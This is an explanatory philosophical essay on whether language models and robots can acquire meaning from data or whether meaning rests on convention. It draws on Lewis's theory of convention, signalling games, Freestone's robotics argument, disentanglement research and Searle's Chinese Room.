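# Can machine learning acquire meaning from data, or is meaning a convention among its users?

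## What are semantic content and convention?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long dogs usually live and gets the reply "Most dogs live ten to thirteen years." The reader takes this as a roughly correct statement about dogs. If the figure had been forty, the reader would have called the reply wrong. Yet the program has had no contact with dogs. It printed the letters "dog" because of numbers it computed, and those numbers resulted from training on an enormous amount of text. Does "dog" in the reply mean anything, and if so, who gives it that meaning?

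When a language model writes "dog", the word may mean dogs because English speakers have used it that way for centuries, or because the particular people who wrote the training text did. Alternatively, the reader may supply the meaning, or the model may have acquired an internal state during training that is about dogs. People who trace the meaning to speakers or readers tend to hold that nothing in a body of data fixes what the data mean, because meaning lies in the shared habits of those who use signs or comes from the observers who interpret them. Their opponents hold that a trained system can acquire meaning from records of how people use signs, from structure it shares with the world, or from training that rewards being right about the world.

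The dispute gets muddled when two questions are treated as one. The first is whether a system can learn what signs mean to people, so that it matches "dog" with dogs the way English speakers do. The second is whether anything means something to the system itself. Answering yes to either leaves the other open. When a dog hears its lead come off the hook, it runs to the door, and most people would grant that the sound means something to it, though it knows next to nothing about what English speakers mean by "lead". A translation program might pair English sentences with Welsh ones faultlessly, yet someone could still doubt that any of those sentences means anything to the program.

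### Form, content and reference

*Form* is the observable side of a sign, apart from what it means, such as the letters d-o-g, the sound of the word, or two lanterns in a tower. Someone looking at a shopping list in a language they can't read can see all of its form. *Semantic content* is what a sign or internal state is about or represents, which allows it to be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. A street map is inaccurate if it puts the station on the wrong side of the river. A coffee stain on the map has no semantic content, so it can't be inaccurate, even if it happens to have the shape of the river.

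*Reference* is the relation between an expression or internal state and the thing it picks out. "Rex" picks out one animal. "The dog that bit the postman" may pick out the same animal, but a person could understand both expressions without knowing that. The two expressions differ in *conceptual role*, the pattern of inferences and associations that links one expression or concept to others. Anyone who hears "the dog that bit the postman" can infer that a postman was bitten, which can't be inferred from "Rex". Philosophers use *grounding* for whatever connects a sign or internal state to the thing it is about, such as a parent pointing at a dog when a toddler first hears the word. *Externalism* is the view that what words refer to depends on history and surroundings, and not only on what is in the user's head.

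*Conventional meaning* is what an expression means in a community's language, whoever utters it, and *speaker meaning* is what a particular speaker intends to convey on a particular occasion. The conventional meaning of "The dog is standing by the door" concerns where a dog is, but someone who says it to a flatmate may mean something closer to "it's your turn to walk him". The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known analysis of speaker meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a simplified version, in which a speaker means that p by doing something with the intention of getting an audience to believe p through recognising that very intention. The chatbot's reply about dogs has a conventional meaning because it is an English sentence, but whether it also has a speaker meaning depends on whether the program has intentions.

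*Derived* content is content that a thing has only because someone else uses or interprets it that way. A knot in a handkerchief can mean "buy dog food" because its owner takes it that way, and next week the same knot can mean "ring the dentist". Ink on paper seems to have derived content too. *Original* content does not depend on an interpreter. The usual example is a thought. When the owner believes that the dog food has run out, the belief is about dog food even if nobody interprets it, and it is true or false depending on what is in the cupboard. Much of the argument over machines concerns whether a model's internal states are more like the knot or more like the belief.

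### How developers train a language model

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how a chatbot produces its reply. Software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. The software that prepares text for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", ignoring the word's Greek roots. The model then replaces each token with a *vector*, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training moves the points so that words used in similar contexts, such as "age" and "epoch", end up close together and farther from "coffee". In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, further layers adjust each token's vector based on the tokens before it, so the vector for "it" can come to depend on the noun that "it" stands for.

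The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The cat is on the", a trained model might rate "mat" highest. An untrained model does no better than chance because its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that turn input into output, start out random. At each training step, the program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap. The usual measure of the gap is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token. If the model gave "mat" a probability of 1/2, the gap is 1 bit, and if it gave "mat" 1/8, the gap is 3 bits. Training repeats this step many times. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

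This procedure favours true or useful continuations only so far as they are more likely to come next. Developers therefore add *post-training*, which rewards the model for answers that people or programs rate as helpful, correct or acceptable. Millière and Buckner describe one popular method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model that scores answers, and then adjust the language model's parameters so that its answers score higher.

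A *text-only model*, one that trains on text with no images, sensors or actions, receives only form. If a sentence in the training text calls dogs reptiles, "reptiles" is the right continuation there. In post-training, people who know what dogs are judge the model's answers, but their judgement reaches the model as a score. Millière and Buckner call it a Redescription Fallacy to conclude from this kind of description alone that such a system can't deal in meaning. They compare it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They seem right, but their objection gives no reason to think that the system can deal in meaning. For evidence on that question, they look to experiments on the behaviour and inner workings of trained models.

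### Lewis's account of convention

"Dog" means what it does in English by convention. Most philosophers start from the definition of convention that the American philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view.

Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people need to fit their choices together and more than one combination would work. For example, two friends want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Neither restaurant is the obvious choice, so each friend has to guess where the other will go. One of Lewis's own examples comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents got into the habit of having the original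 caller ring back while the other person waited. It would have worked almost as well for the other person to ring back while the original caller waited.

Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), gives a rough definition first and then refines it. In the refined version, a regularity R in the behaviour of a population, in some recurring situation, is a convention when the members have common knowledge of the following:

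1. everyone conforms to R;
2. everyone expects the others to conform;
3. people have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. each wants everybody to conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is some other regularity, R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, and each would want everybody to follow R′ provided that at least all but one did.

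Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis finally allowed for occasional exceptions to the conformity. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. Everyone eats, but eating isn't a convention, because there is no alternative. Americans drive on the right by convention, because driving on the left would have worked as well, as it does in Britain. It is still a convention even though police fine drivers who break it. Lewis remarks that if he expected the other drivers to be on the left, he would be there too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol".

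On Lewis's account, a convention doesn't have to begin with an agreement. This matters for language because, as Bertrand Russell pointed out, speechless elders could hardly have met to decide what to call a cow. A convention can grow out of precedent when people happen to coordinate once, expect the same again, and so have a reason to repeat it. Even a convention that did start with an agreement can outlive it. For example, four campers agree to look for firewood in four different directions. Years later they've forgotten the agreement, and Thomas, who never heard of it, has taken Morgan's place. He still walks north because the others walk east, south and west.

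Nearly all of Lewis's conditions have drawn objections. The most relevant here concern how much the participants have to understand. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members don't know of any alternative, yet they still seem to speak by convention. Ruth Millikan went further and dropped reasons from the definition altogether. For her, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent, even if they copy it without reflection. *Convention for One Thought* contends that a single person can have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that coordinate a past self with a future one, such as always leaving the keys in the same bowl. Whether a machine could meet Lewis's conditions, or one of these looser sets, is a separate dispute.

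### From convention to language

Lewis counted the use of a language among his examples of convention. People in parts of Wales speak Welsh because they expect their neighbours to, and each wants to use whatever the neighbours will understand. In a remark that anticipates his later theory, Lewis adds that a man who lies in Welsh uses the language but violates its convention.

Lewis's later theory appeared in 1975 in the paper "Languages and Language". It treats a language as an abstract object, a function that pairs each sentence with the conditions under which it is true. (Keiser (2021), in *On Meaning Without Use*, uses a looser version, a set of pairs of expressions and meanings.) There are infinitely many such functions. English is one, and another, which we can call Swapped English, is the same except that "dog" and "cat" have changed places, so "Rex is a dog" is true in Swapped English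 when Rex is a cat. Both functions exist in the sense that numbers do. Lewis has to explain why people in Ohio speak English and not Swapped English, given that the two contain exactly the same strings of letters.

For Lewis, a population uses a language when it has a convention of *truthfulness and trust* in that language, sustained by an interest in communication. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes him as saying that to be truthful in a language is "to try never to utter any sentences" of it that are not true in it. To be trusting is to believe that the sentences others utter are true in it. People in Ohio try to say "Rex is a dog" only when Rex is a dog, and their hearers come to believe that he is one. Nobody there is truthful or trusting in Swapped English. Lewis had to amend his definition of convention to cover trust, because coming to believe something isn't an action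 and people don't usually have preferences about their own beliefs. He replaced the fourth condition with the requirement only that the expectation of conformity give everyone a good reason to conform. That reason can be practical, for actions, or evidential, for beliefs. According to another article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result is that everyone is truthful and trusting, everyone believes that the others are, and that belief gives each a reason to be so too.

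Critics object to this on several grounds. Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams doubt that people are truthful and trusting often enough. A related objection is that expecting truthfulness from others gives a person a reason to speak truly only if that person wants to inform, while a liar can exploit the same expectation. Another objection concerns sentences that nobody will ever use. Keiser's example begins "I know someone who knows someone who knows someone" and can be extended indefinitely. Suppose a language matches English on every sentence short enough for people to handle but differs on the longer ones. Everything that English speakers do fits both languages equally well, so it is unclear how their habits could select English. Keiser replies that the objection assumes a single grammar for the public language, and that on any workable idea of such a grammar, convention settles the long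 sentences too. This dispute matters little for "dog", a short word in daily use.

Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson accept that there are linguistic conventions but deny that they are fundamental to language. Still, nearly all philosophers accept that the link between a word and what it stands for is arbitrary, with a few possible exceptions such as onomatopoeia. They disagree about how much a theory of social convention explains.

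For the question about machines, the most important feature of Lewis's theory may be its assumption that speakers already have beliefs, intentions and expectations, which themselves have content. *Communication and Representation* (2020) notes that this assumption is one reason why philosophers who wanted a naturalistic account of meaning long saw little use in his model. In this picture, words derive their content from thoughts, but the theory of convention does not explain how thoughts get theirs.

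### The lantern game

Lewis also studied something much simpler than a language, using the story of Paul Revere's ride. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British are coming. Revere can't, but he can see the lanterns the sexton hangs in the church tower, and he decides where the militia will defend. Lepore and Stone remark in *David Lewis on Convention* that the lanterns in themselves are little more than decorative. Suppose that the British are equally likely to come by land or by sea, that the sexton hangs one lantern or two, and that Revere defends the land route or the shore. Both men get a payoff of 1 if the defence matches the attack and 0 if it doesn't.

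A rule for the sexton assigns a number of lanterns to each of the two states, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible rules. A rule for Revere assigns a defence to each of the two signals, which again makes 4. That gives 16 pairs, with these average payoffs:

| Sexton's rule | Revere: one = land, two = sea | Revere: one = sea, two = land | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by sea | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
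| One if by sea, two if by land | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two of the 16 pairs are perfect codes, which Lewis called signalling systems, and they are equally good. Two more fail every time. The other twelve do as well as a coin toss. In some of these, neither player can do better by changing his rule alone. For example, if the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always defends the land route, the lantern carries no information, but neither man can improve the result by himself.

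Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, measures the information a signal gives a receiver about a state as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the state's probability given the signal to its probability beforehand. Before there is a code, a single lantern leaves the probability of "land" at 1/2, so it gives log₂(½ ÷ ½) = 0 bits of information about that state. Once both men follow "one if by land", a single lantern raises that probability to 1 and gives log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. The probability of "sea" falls to zero and the logarithm for it to minus infinity, which means that state is ruled out. Even then, the signal's meaning remains rather coarse. Lepore and Stone note that one lantern could mean that the British are coming by land or be an instruction to prepare the land defences, and nothing in the game favours one reading over the other.

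Lewis assumed that the players were rational and had common knowledge of their situation. According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so a code can arise without anyone planning it.

The number of perfect codes grows quickly with the number of states. In a game with three states, three signals and three acts, each player has 3³ = 27 rules, which makes 729 pairs, and 6 of them are perfect codes. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, points out that permuting the signals can turn any perfect code into any other, so he calls their meaning "purely conventional". With n states, signals and acts, the sender has n signals to choose from for the first state, n − 1 for the second, and so on, and the receiver's rule must undo the sender's.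 There are therefore n × (n − 1) × … × 1 = n! perfect codes. Ten states give 3,628,800, and specifying which one is in use takes log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8 bits.

An outsider who sees only the signals cannot learn any of those 21.8 bits if the ten states are equally common and follow one another at random. Under every code, each signal then turns up a tenth of the time, and any particular run of k signals has probability (1/10)^k. The record therefore fits all 3,628,800 codes equally well, however many nights it covers.

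The argument depends on the assumption that the states are equally common. In the two-state case, the British might instead come by land nine times in ten. An outsider who knows this, and who initially thinks the two perfect codes equally likely, can be 90 per cent confident in "one if by land" after seeing a single lantern. That observation provides about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the code. But the outsider had to learn from another source which attack was more common.

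Suppose the outsider now sees each signal together with its state, such as seven lanterns and what the British did that night. The first pairing cuts the possible codes from 10! to 9!, which supplies log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A second pairing, with a new state, supplies log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and the ninth supplies 1 bit. The tenth supplies nothing, since only one signal and one state remain. The total is 21.8 bits. If states occur at random, seeing nine different ones takes about 19 nights on average. These figures assume the outsider knows that the players are using some perfect code and will not change it.

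A list of such pairings is a small example of *records of use*, data that show people applying signs or handling objects. A log of troop movements that doesn't mention lanterns would be *environmental data*, measurements of the surroundings that don't record how people treat what is measured. In the equal-frequency game, we can no more infer the code from that log than from the lantern record.

### Parties and onlookers

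Suppose a British spy on a hill can see both the tower and the shore. The spy soon reads the lanterns as well as Revere can, and has learned what the signals mean to the people who use them. But the spy is not a party to the convention, because the sexton didn't choose his lanterns with the spy's expectations in mind, and the militia still turns out in the right place if the spy misreads the signal.

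An innkeeper across the river also watches the tower, and has made up a private scheme in which one lantern means that the sexton had fish for supper and two mean mutton. The scheme is as arbitrary as the code, but the innkeeper can swap fish and mutton tomorrow without changing anything that happens in Boston. If the sexton swaps his lanterns without telling Revere, or Revere alone changes his reading, the militia goes to the wrong place and the payoff drops from 1 to 0. Skyrms calls this kind of equilibrium strict, because anyone who departs from it alone does worse. Each man keeps to the code because the other does, while the innkeeper has no comparable reason to keep his labels. An engineer who finds a number inside a language model that rises whenever the text concerns dogs, and names it "the dog feature", may have chosen that name far more carefully than the innkeeper chose his labels.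 Renaming it would still not change the model's output.

Some signals guide behaviour without being conventions in Lewis's sense. Honeybees dance to show one another the distance and direction of nectar, and some evidence suggests that different species dance differently, so other dances would have worked. But Lepore and Stone point out that an individual bee may have little alternative to dancing as it does, and that we need not suppose it has expectations about the other bees. Lewis applied the same standard to people. He wrote that a child may conform to the local way of speaking without having any reason to, and that such a child is "not party to the convention" and has incomplete competence in the language.

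## Can data about the world contain the meanings people give to things?

Some robotics engineers hope to build a machine that can enter an unfamiliar house, look around, and work out what the rooms and objects mean to the people who live there. In *Semantics in Robotics* (2024), Jamie Freestone, a philosopher of mind at the Australian National University's engineering school, argues that no machine could do this by looking alone, because the information isn't in the house. An outsider with a log of troop movements but no record of the lanterns could not work out Revere's code, and Freestone thinks a robot in a strange kitchen is in much the same position.

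### A mug that nobody drinks from

*Semantics for Robotic Mapping, Perception and Interaction* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that robotics engineers use the word "semantics" widely but seldom define it. They generally mean the information a robot needs to deal with people: labels such as "mug", kinds of place such as "bedroom", and the uses of objects, which engineers call *affordances*. Freestone points out that all of these depend on what people do, such as calling a thing a mug or sleeping in a particular room.

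The main example is an ornamental mug. It may have the same shape as the mugs in the cupboard, and a robot could correctly calculate that it would hold tea, but the family doesn't drink from it. To know that, the robot would have to know how these people have behaved in the past. The argument has four steps:

1. The labels, places and uses that a robot needs are regularities in how people behave towards things.
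2. A regularity is a history, since it takes several occasions to make one.
3. A present scene doesn't contain that history.
4. So data from a scene without people in it can't yield the semantics, however well the robot analyses them.

The same goes for humans. A guest who walks into the kitchen can't tell that the mug is an ornament either, and more intelligence wouldn't help. The guest seems to see at once what everything is for, but Freestone thinks the guest is remembering other kitchens and projecting those memories onto this one. Someone who sees a dog may likewise seem to see that it belongs indoors and likes to be petted, though neither fact is in the light reaching the eye.

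Two other examples mix physical facts with custom. A robot that hands someone a pair of scissors has to find a firm grip, which depends on their shape, but it should also hold them by the blades so that the person can take the handles. Freestone counts the second requirement as a convention. A robot that sees a bed may reasonably guess that the room is a bedroom, but it could be a studio flat, a garage where the family is storing the bed until they sell it, or a room that everyone in the house calls "the study", though guests sometimes sleep there. According to Freestone, the only correct answer is the one the residents have settled on.

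Freestone distinguishes two views of semantics. The conventional view is that semantics consists of data about human behaviour, which engineers supply or a robot learns separately and then links to its sensor data. The "contentful" view is that the meaning is already in the sensor data, so a clever enough program could extract it without learning anything about people. Freestone accepts the conventional view and calls the contentful one incoherent, but grants that most working engineers hold the conventional view without having spelled it out.

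Some of the engineers Freestone quotes as opponents do not clearly hold the contentful view. Kostavelis and Gasteratos, for example, want a robot to "generalize the knowledge gained by exploring a specific spot" to similar places. That sounds like learning from some rooms and applying the lessons to others, which Freestone allows. Freestone's criticism better fits a proposal by Shi and colleagues for a "semantic encoder", a device in a communication network that would detect the meaning of a signal and discard the rest.

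### What Shannon set aside

Claude Shannon founded information theory with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a paper about systems such as the telegraph and the telephone. On its first page, he grants that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to things or are correlated with them. He then writes, "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." His reason is that the designer doesn't know which message a customer will choose, so the system has to be able to carry any of them.

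The designer of a communication system needs to know how many messages are possible and how likely each one is. If a sender picks one of 16 equally likely messages, the choice carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, whatever the messages are about. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver gives an extreme example in which the only two messages are the whole King James Bible, represented by a closed circuit, and the word "Yes", represented by an open one. Choosing between them takes a single bit.

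Freestone compares a robot's surroundings to a message without a sender. An engineer can measure a message's statistics by examining the message, but its meaning depends on what the receiver has learned to associate with it. Similarly, a robot can measure a mug, but the mug's meaning lies in how people respond to it, and data about those responses are separate from measurements of the mug.

The analogy is helpful, but Shannon's remark doesn't prove much about learning. He was explaining what a telephone engineer can ignore, not claiming that nobody could discover what messages mean by studying them alongside the events they concern, as the outsider did by seeing each lantern signal together with the attack that followed. Freestone also credits Shannon with treating semantics as a message's effect on a human receiver, but Shannon mentions only what messages refer to or correlate with. And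 Weaver warned that even if the semantic aspects are irrelevant to engineering, the engineering aspects are not "necessarily irrelevant to the semantic aspects".

### Four challenges with a fork

Freestone thinks that uses are harder than labels, because most of them involve several objects at once. Cutting takes something sharp and something that will give way. Nobody could read a recipe for meringue off the physical properties of eggs, sugar, a whisk and an oven. To sort out what engineers are asking for, Freestone distinguishes four challenges, with the fork as the running example:

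| | The robot is given the object | The robot has to choose the object |
|---|---|---|
| **Known use** | *Ethnographer:* copy the local custom, such as spearing food with a fork | *Survivalist:* find a substitute, such as a fork for combing hair or a sharp stick for spearing food |
| **New use** | *Archaeologist:* work out what an unfamiliar object was for, such as a fork that people used only for oysters | *Inventor:* combine objects in a new way, such as a fork in a new contraption or game |

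A robot can meet the ethnographer's challenge if someone shows it the custom or it learns by dealing with people. An advanced robot might also meet the survivalist's challenge, but Freestone doubts that people would welcome the results, since a robot looking for a heavy doorstop might choose the urn that holds grandma's ashes. The archaeologist's challenge is to work out an object's use when its users are gone, relying on what lay near the object and on uses already known from elsewhere. Freestone thinks a machine that could meet the inventor's challenge, by listing the possible uses of a combination of objects on sight, would be a superintelligence, and that using it on cutlery would be a waste.

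The argument about conventions applies to only half of the challenges in this table. By Freestone's own account, the survivalist's and inventor's challenges don't depend on custom, so their difficulty lies in physics and imagination. Freestone's judgement that the inventor's challenge is impossible in the near term is a forecast about ability, made in 2024, and doesn't follow from any fact about mugs. It also relies on a very demanding standard, because people invent new uses for things without being able to list all the possible ones. Since a robot can learn the ethnographer's customs by watching, the argument applies fully only to the archaeologist's challenge, where the record of use is missing.

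### What Freestone concedes

Freestone says that robots "should, in principle, be able to learn anything conventional". A robot can learn how people customarily use an object from enough footage of them using it, but not from data that leave the people out.

Suppose that people in a house use any given everyday mug on one day in ten, independently from day to day, and that one mug in twenty is an ornament nobody uses. A robot can then estimate whether a particular mug is an ornament by watching it, without being told anything about that mug. If the robot sees nobody use the mug for n days, the probability that it is an ornament is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ), which is about 55 per cent after thirty days and 97 per cent after sixty.

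Diamant (2009), in *Machine Learning*, denies even this. He holds that semantics is a property of observers, who share it by agreement, and concludes that machine learning is useless for extracting it. He says designers must supply the knowledge ready-made, which he calls "machine teaching". *Cognitive Robotics* (2014) applies the same view to robots and their sensor data. But even if meaning belongs to observers and not to the things they observe, their behaviour can still reveal it, just as the British spy on the hill learned the lantern code without the sexton's help. Recordings of observers' behaviour are also data.

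Freestone's version is therefore more plausible, but it rules out much less. It doesn't apply to a robot trained on videos of people cooking. It also doesn't seem to apply to a language model, since text is a record of people using words.

### Groups without names

A clustering program, which sorts items by similarity, can separate blue mugs from white ones in a photograph of a cupboard, but it can't tell from the photograph which mugs are for drinking and which are for show. Two families could each own ten blue mugs and ten white ones, arranged identically in identical cupboards. One family might drink from the blue mugs and keep the white ones for show, while the other does the reverse. Photographs of the two cupboards would be the same, so a program that has only the photographs must give the same answer for both houses. If its labels are correct for one house, they will be wrong for the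 other.

If the program knows that each family drinks from cups of only one colour, seeing someone drink tea once is enough to show which colour that family uses. With ten groups and ten names, nine labelled examples from different groups are enough to match every name to its group, just as nine pairings were enough for the ten-state lantern code.

Sometimes even the groups are in doubt. Researchers in *unsupervised learning* (learning from data without labels) have tried to get programs to discover the separate factors that produce a set of images, such as an object's size, colour and position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that programs cannot do this in general without built-in assumptions.

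Suppose a potter chooses the height and width of each mug independently, each from a normal distribution. Let h and w be the height and width, measured in standard deviations from the average. We could instead describe each mug by its bulk, b = (h + w)/√2, and its slimness, s = (h − w)/√2. Bulk and slimness are also independent, and each has the same normal distribution as h and w. A mug one standard deviation taller than average and of average width has h = 1 and w = 0, so b and s are both about 0.71. If the potter changes only the height, both bulk and slimness change.

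A second potter who chose bulk and slimness independently would make the same mugs in the same proportions as the first. Data on the mugs alone therefore can't determine whether a program should describe them by height and width or by bulk and slimness. The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors, and to distributions other than the normal. There are infinitely many ways to mix every factor with every other without changing the distribution of the data. Even infinite data would not help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

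Locatello and colleagues said the task might still be possible in practice, since real data have structure that a method's built-in assumptions may happen to fit. They tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The settings and the random numbers that started each run seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they couldn't reliably pick out the good models without labels.

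Researchers have since studied what extra information is enough. Video is one promising source, because successive frames usually show the same objects with only a few things changed. In 2020 Locatello and other collaborators proved that, under certain assumptions, a program can recover the factors from pairs of images if it knows how many factors differ within each pair, even if it doesn't know which ones. But the program doesn't learn what people call the factors. It may learn that mugs vary in two separate ways without learning that English speakers call one of them "height".

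Built-in assumptions can help with height and width because the same assumption may be right wherever there are mugs. They can't help with the two cupboards, because any assumption that favours blue mugs for drinking will be wrong in the second house. This seems a better argument for Freestone's conclusion than the one about histories, because it shows that looking must fail whenever two different customs leave the same scene behind.

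### Dust and unbroken vases

Different customs usually leave different physical traces. A mug that people drink from gets tea stains, while one kept as an ornament gathers dust. If dust takes sixty days to build up, one photograph of a dusty mug can be as informative as sixty days of watching it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested this kind of inference in small simulated rooms. In one of them, a person called Alice had been walking about for some time, and a fragile vase stood in the middle of the floor. The robot saw only the room as she left it. It was told to go to a purple door and given no instructions about the vase. For each thing Alice might care about, it added up the probabilities of all the past routes that could have left the room in its present state. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably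 have broken this one, so the robot inferred that she did mind and went around it. In another test, the robot had no assigned task. It saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and went on picking them.

The method failed in a room where the vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice. Finding the vase intact there was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it. With less information, the robot spared the vase: when it didn't know where Alice had started, it had to consider routes that passed the vase. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to simulated moving bodies and reproduced a skill from a single snapshot of a body performing it.

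These experiments count against the third step of Freestone's argument, because they show that a present scene can contain evidence of how people have behaved, even with nobody in it. Freestone could reply that Alice's concern for her vase is a preference and not a convention. That is true, but dust on a mug can reveal a custom in the same way. A stronger reply is that Shah and colleagues gave the robot the rules by which the room changes, a list of features to attend to, and a model of Alice as someone who more or less pursues her goals. Without such knowledge about people, the robot could not infer from the unbroken vase that Alice cared about it. Still, this is general knowledge, which a robot could bring from elsewhere. Nobody has to supply the history of this particular household, which is what Freestone said the robot lacked.

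Counting stains and dust as records of use would save the argument, but its conclusion would then apply to very few rooms that people have lived in.

How much a scene reveals depends on whether people's behaviour leaves marks on it. In the vase room, the robot learned little about Alice's attitude to carpets, because walking on a carpet there didn't alter it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a carpet that does show footprints. If that carpet is pristine, a robot can infer that people avoid walking on it. Labels are at the other extreme, because calling an animal "dog" doesn't change the animal. A photograph of a dog with no writing in it is equally compatible with the English word and the Welsh one. DeVault, Oved and Stone argue that links to sensor data can't by themselves explain the specific, stable meanings of words, which depend on how speakers coordinate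 with one another. Freestone's argument is strongest for labels and weaker for places and uses.

### Meaning without convention

Some things seem to have meaning without any convention. Smoke means fire, though nobody agreed that it should. Grice called this *natural meaning*, and it consists of a reliable connection in the world. Suppose a hillside burns on one day in a hundred, and a camera detects smoke on 90 per cent of days with a fire and 1 per cent of days without one. Detecting smoke then raises the probability of fire from 1 per cent to about 48 per cent, which is about 5.6 bits of information in favour of fire. A robot could learn this connection from sensor records that contain no humans.

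Freestone can accept all of this, because the argument is about human customs and smoke from a burning hillside isn't a custom. A robot with the right sensors could learn from smoke above the Sistine Chapel that something is burning, but not that white smoke means a new pope. Natural meaning also falls short of semantic content, because it can't be false. If smoke appears without a fire, an observer may draw the wrong conclusion, but the smoke hasn't misrepresented anything.

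Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information without relying on convention, and their definition allows for error. They start from the statistical correlation between a system and its surroundings, and count as semantic only the part that the system needs to keep existing. To find that part, they scramble the correlation and check whether the system becomes less likely to survive. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble over the next year, and hurricanes moved to other patches of warm sea are still blowing an hour later. But birds that have hidden food are more likely to die if they are moved to a random part of the forest, because their memories no longer match where the food is. Information can also do harm, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it,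 and Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat such cases as misrepresentation.

In their example, a simulated creature starts in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the creature knows which, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. But it can eat food that is one place away, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end (probability 1/5), at the right end (1/5) or in one of the three middle places (3/5). That takes 2 × ⅕ × log₂ 5 + ⅗ × log₂(5/3), or about 1.37 bits, so the other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

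Freestone replies that meaning of this kind is still relative to a receiver, because the same data affect different organisms differently, depending on their history. That is a fair point about receivers, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately left history out of their definition. By their measure, a bird assembled this morning with the right memories would score as well as one that had hidden the food itself. If they are right, meaning doesn't require a history or a custom. Freestone avoids the conflict by reserving the word "semantics" in robotics for human behaviour. That is reasonable for someone designing a household robot, who needs to know what the mug means to the family, but it leaves open whether anything could mean something to the robot. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't fully settle that either, because in their framework the scientist chooses the measure of survival, the timescale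 and the line between the system and its surroundings.

Physics is a harder problem for Freestone than smoke or birds. Freestone accepts that physics rules some uses out, so that a robot can tell that a fork won't serve as a liquid, and that conventions needn't be completely arbitrary, since no country is likely to adopt driving down the middle of the road. But the scissors example doesn't fit Lewis's definition of a convention, which requires an alternative that people would be happy to follow if everyone else did. Offering the blades first is not such an alternative. Freestone uses a looser definition, on which any regularity widely observed by a group counts if its members could have acted otherwise. That definition includes customs that have good reasons behind them, which a robot may be able to work out. A robot that knew that blades cut skin, and that people dislike being cut, could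 figure out which end of the scissors to offer, though not which of two identical pairs the family keeps for fabric.

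## Is a machine's meaning only assigned by outside observers?

Diamant's view that semantics belongs to observers resembles a much better-known one held by the American philosopher John Searle. He argued that a computer's symbols mean nothing until somebody interprets them, however well the computer handles them. If he is right, a robot could watch the family with the mugs for years and learn to sort every mug correctly without having any state that was about mugs.

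### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this wasn't stated in the story, because Schank's group had given it general information about restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

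To test this, Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching shapes across batches and for handing certain shapes back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the rules a program. The rules are so good that his replies look like a native speaker's. He answers questions about stories in English equally well, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

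*Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (Searle, 1990) sets out the argument as three premises and a conclusion. Searle uses "syntax" to mean what a system can do with symbols by their form alone.

1. Computer programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. Therefore, running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor guarantees one.

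Searle uses the room to support the third premise. He concludes only that the right program would not be enough to make a machine think. He still thinks that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines, and he leaves open whether people could build another kind of machine that thinks.

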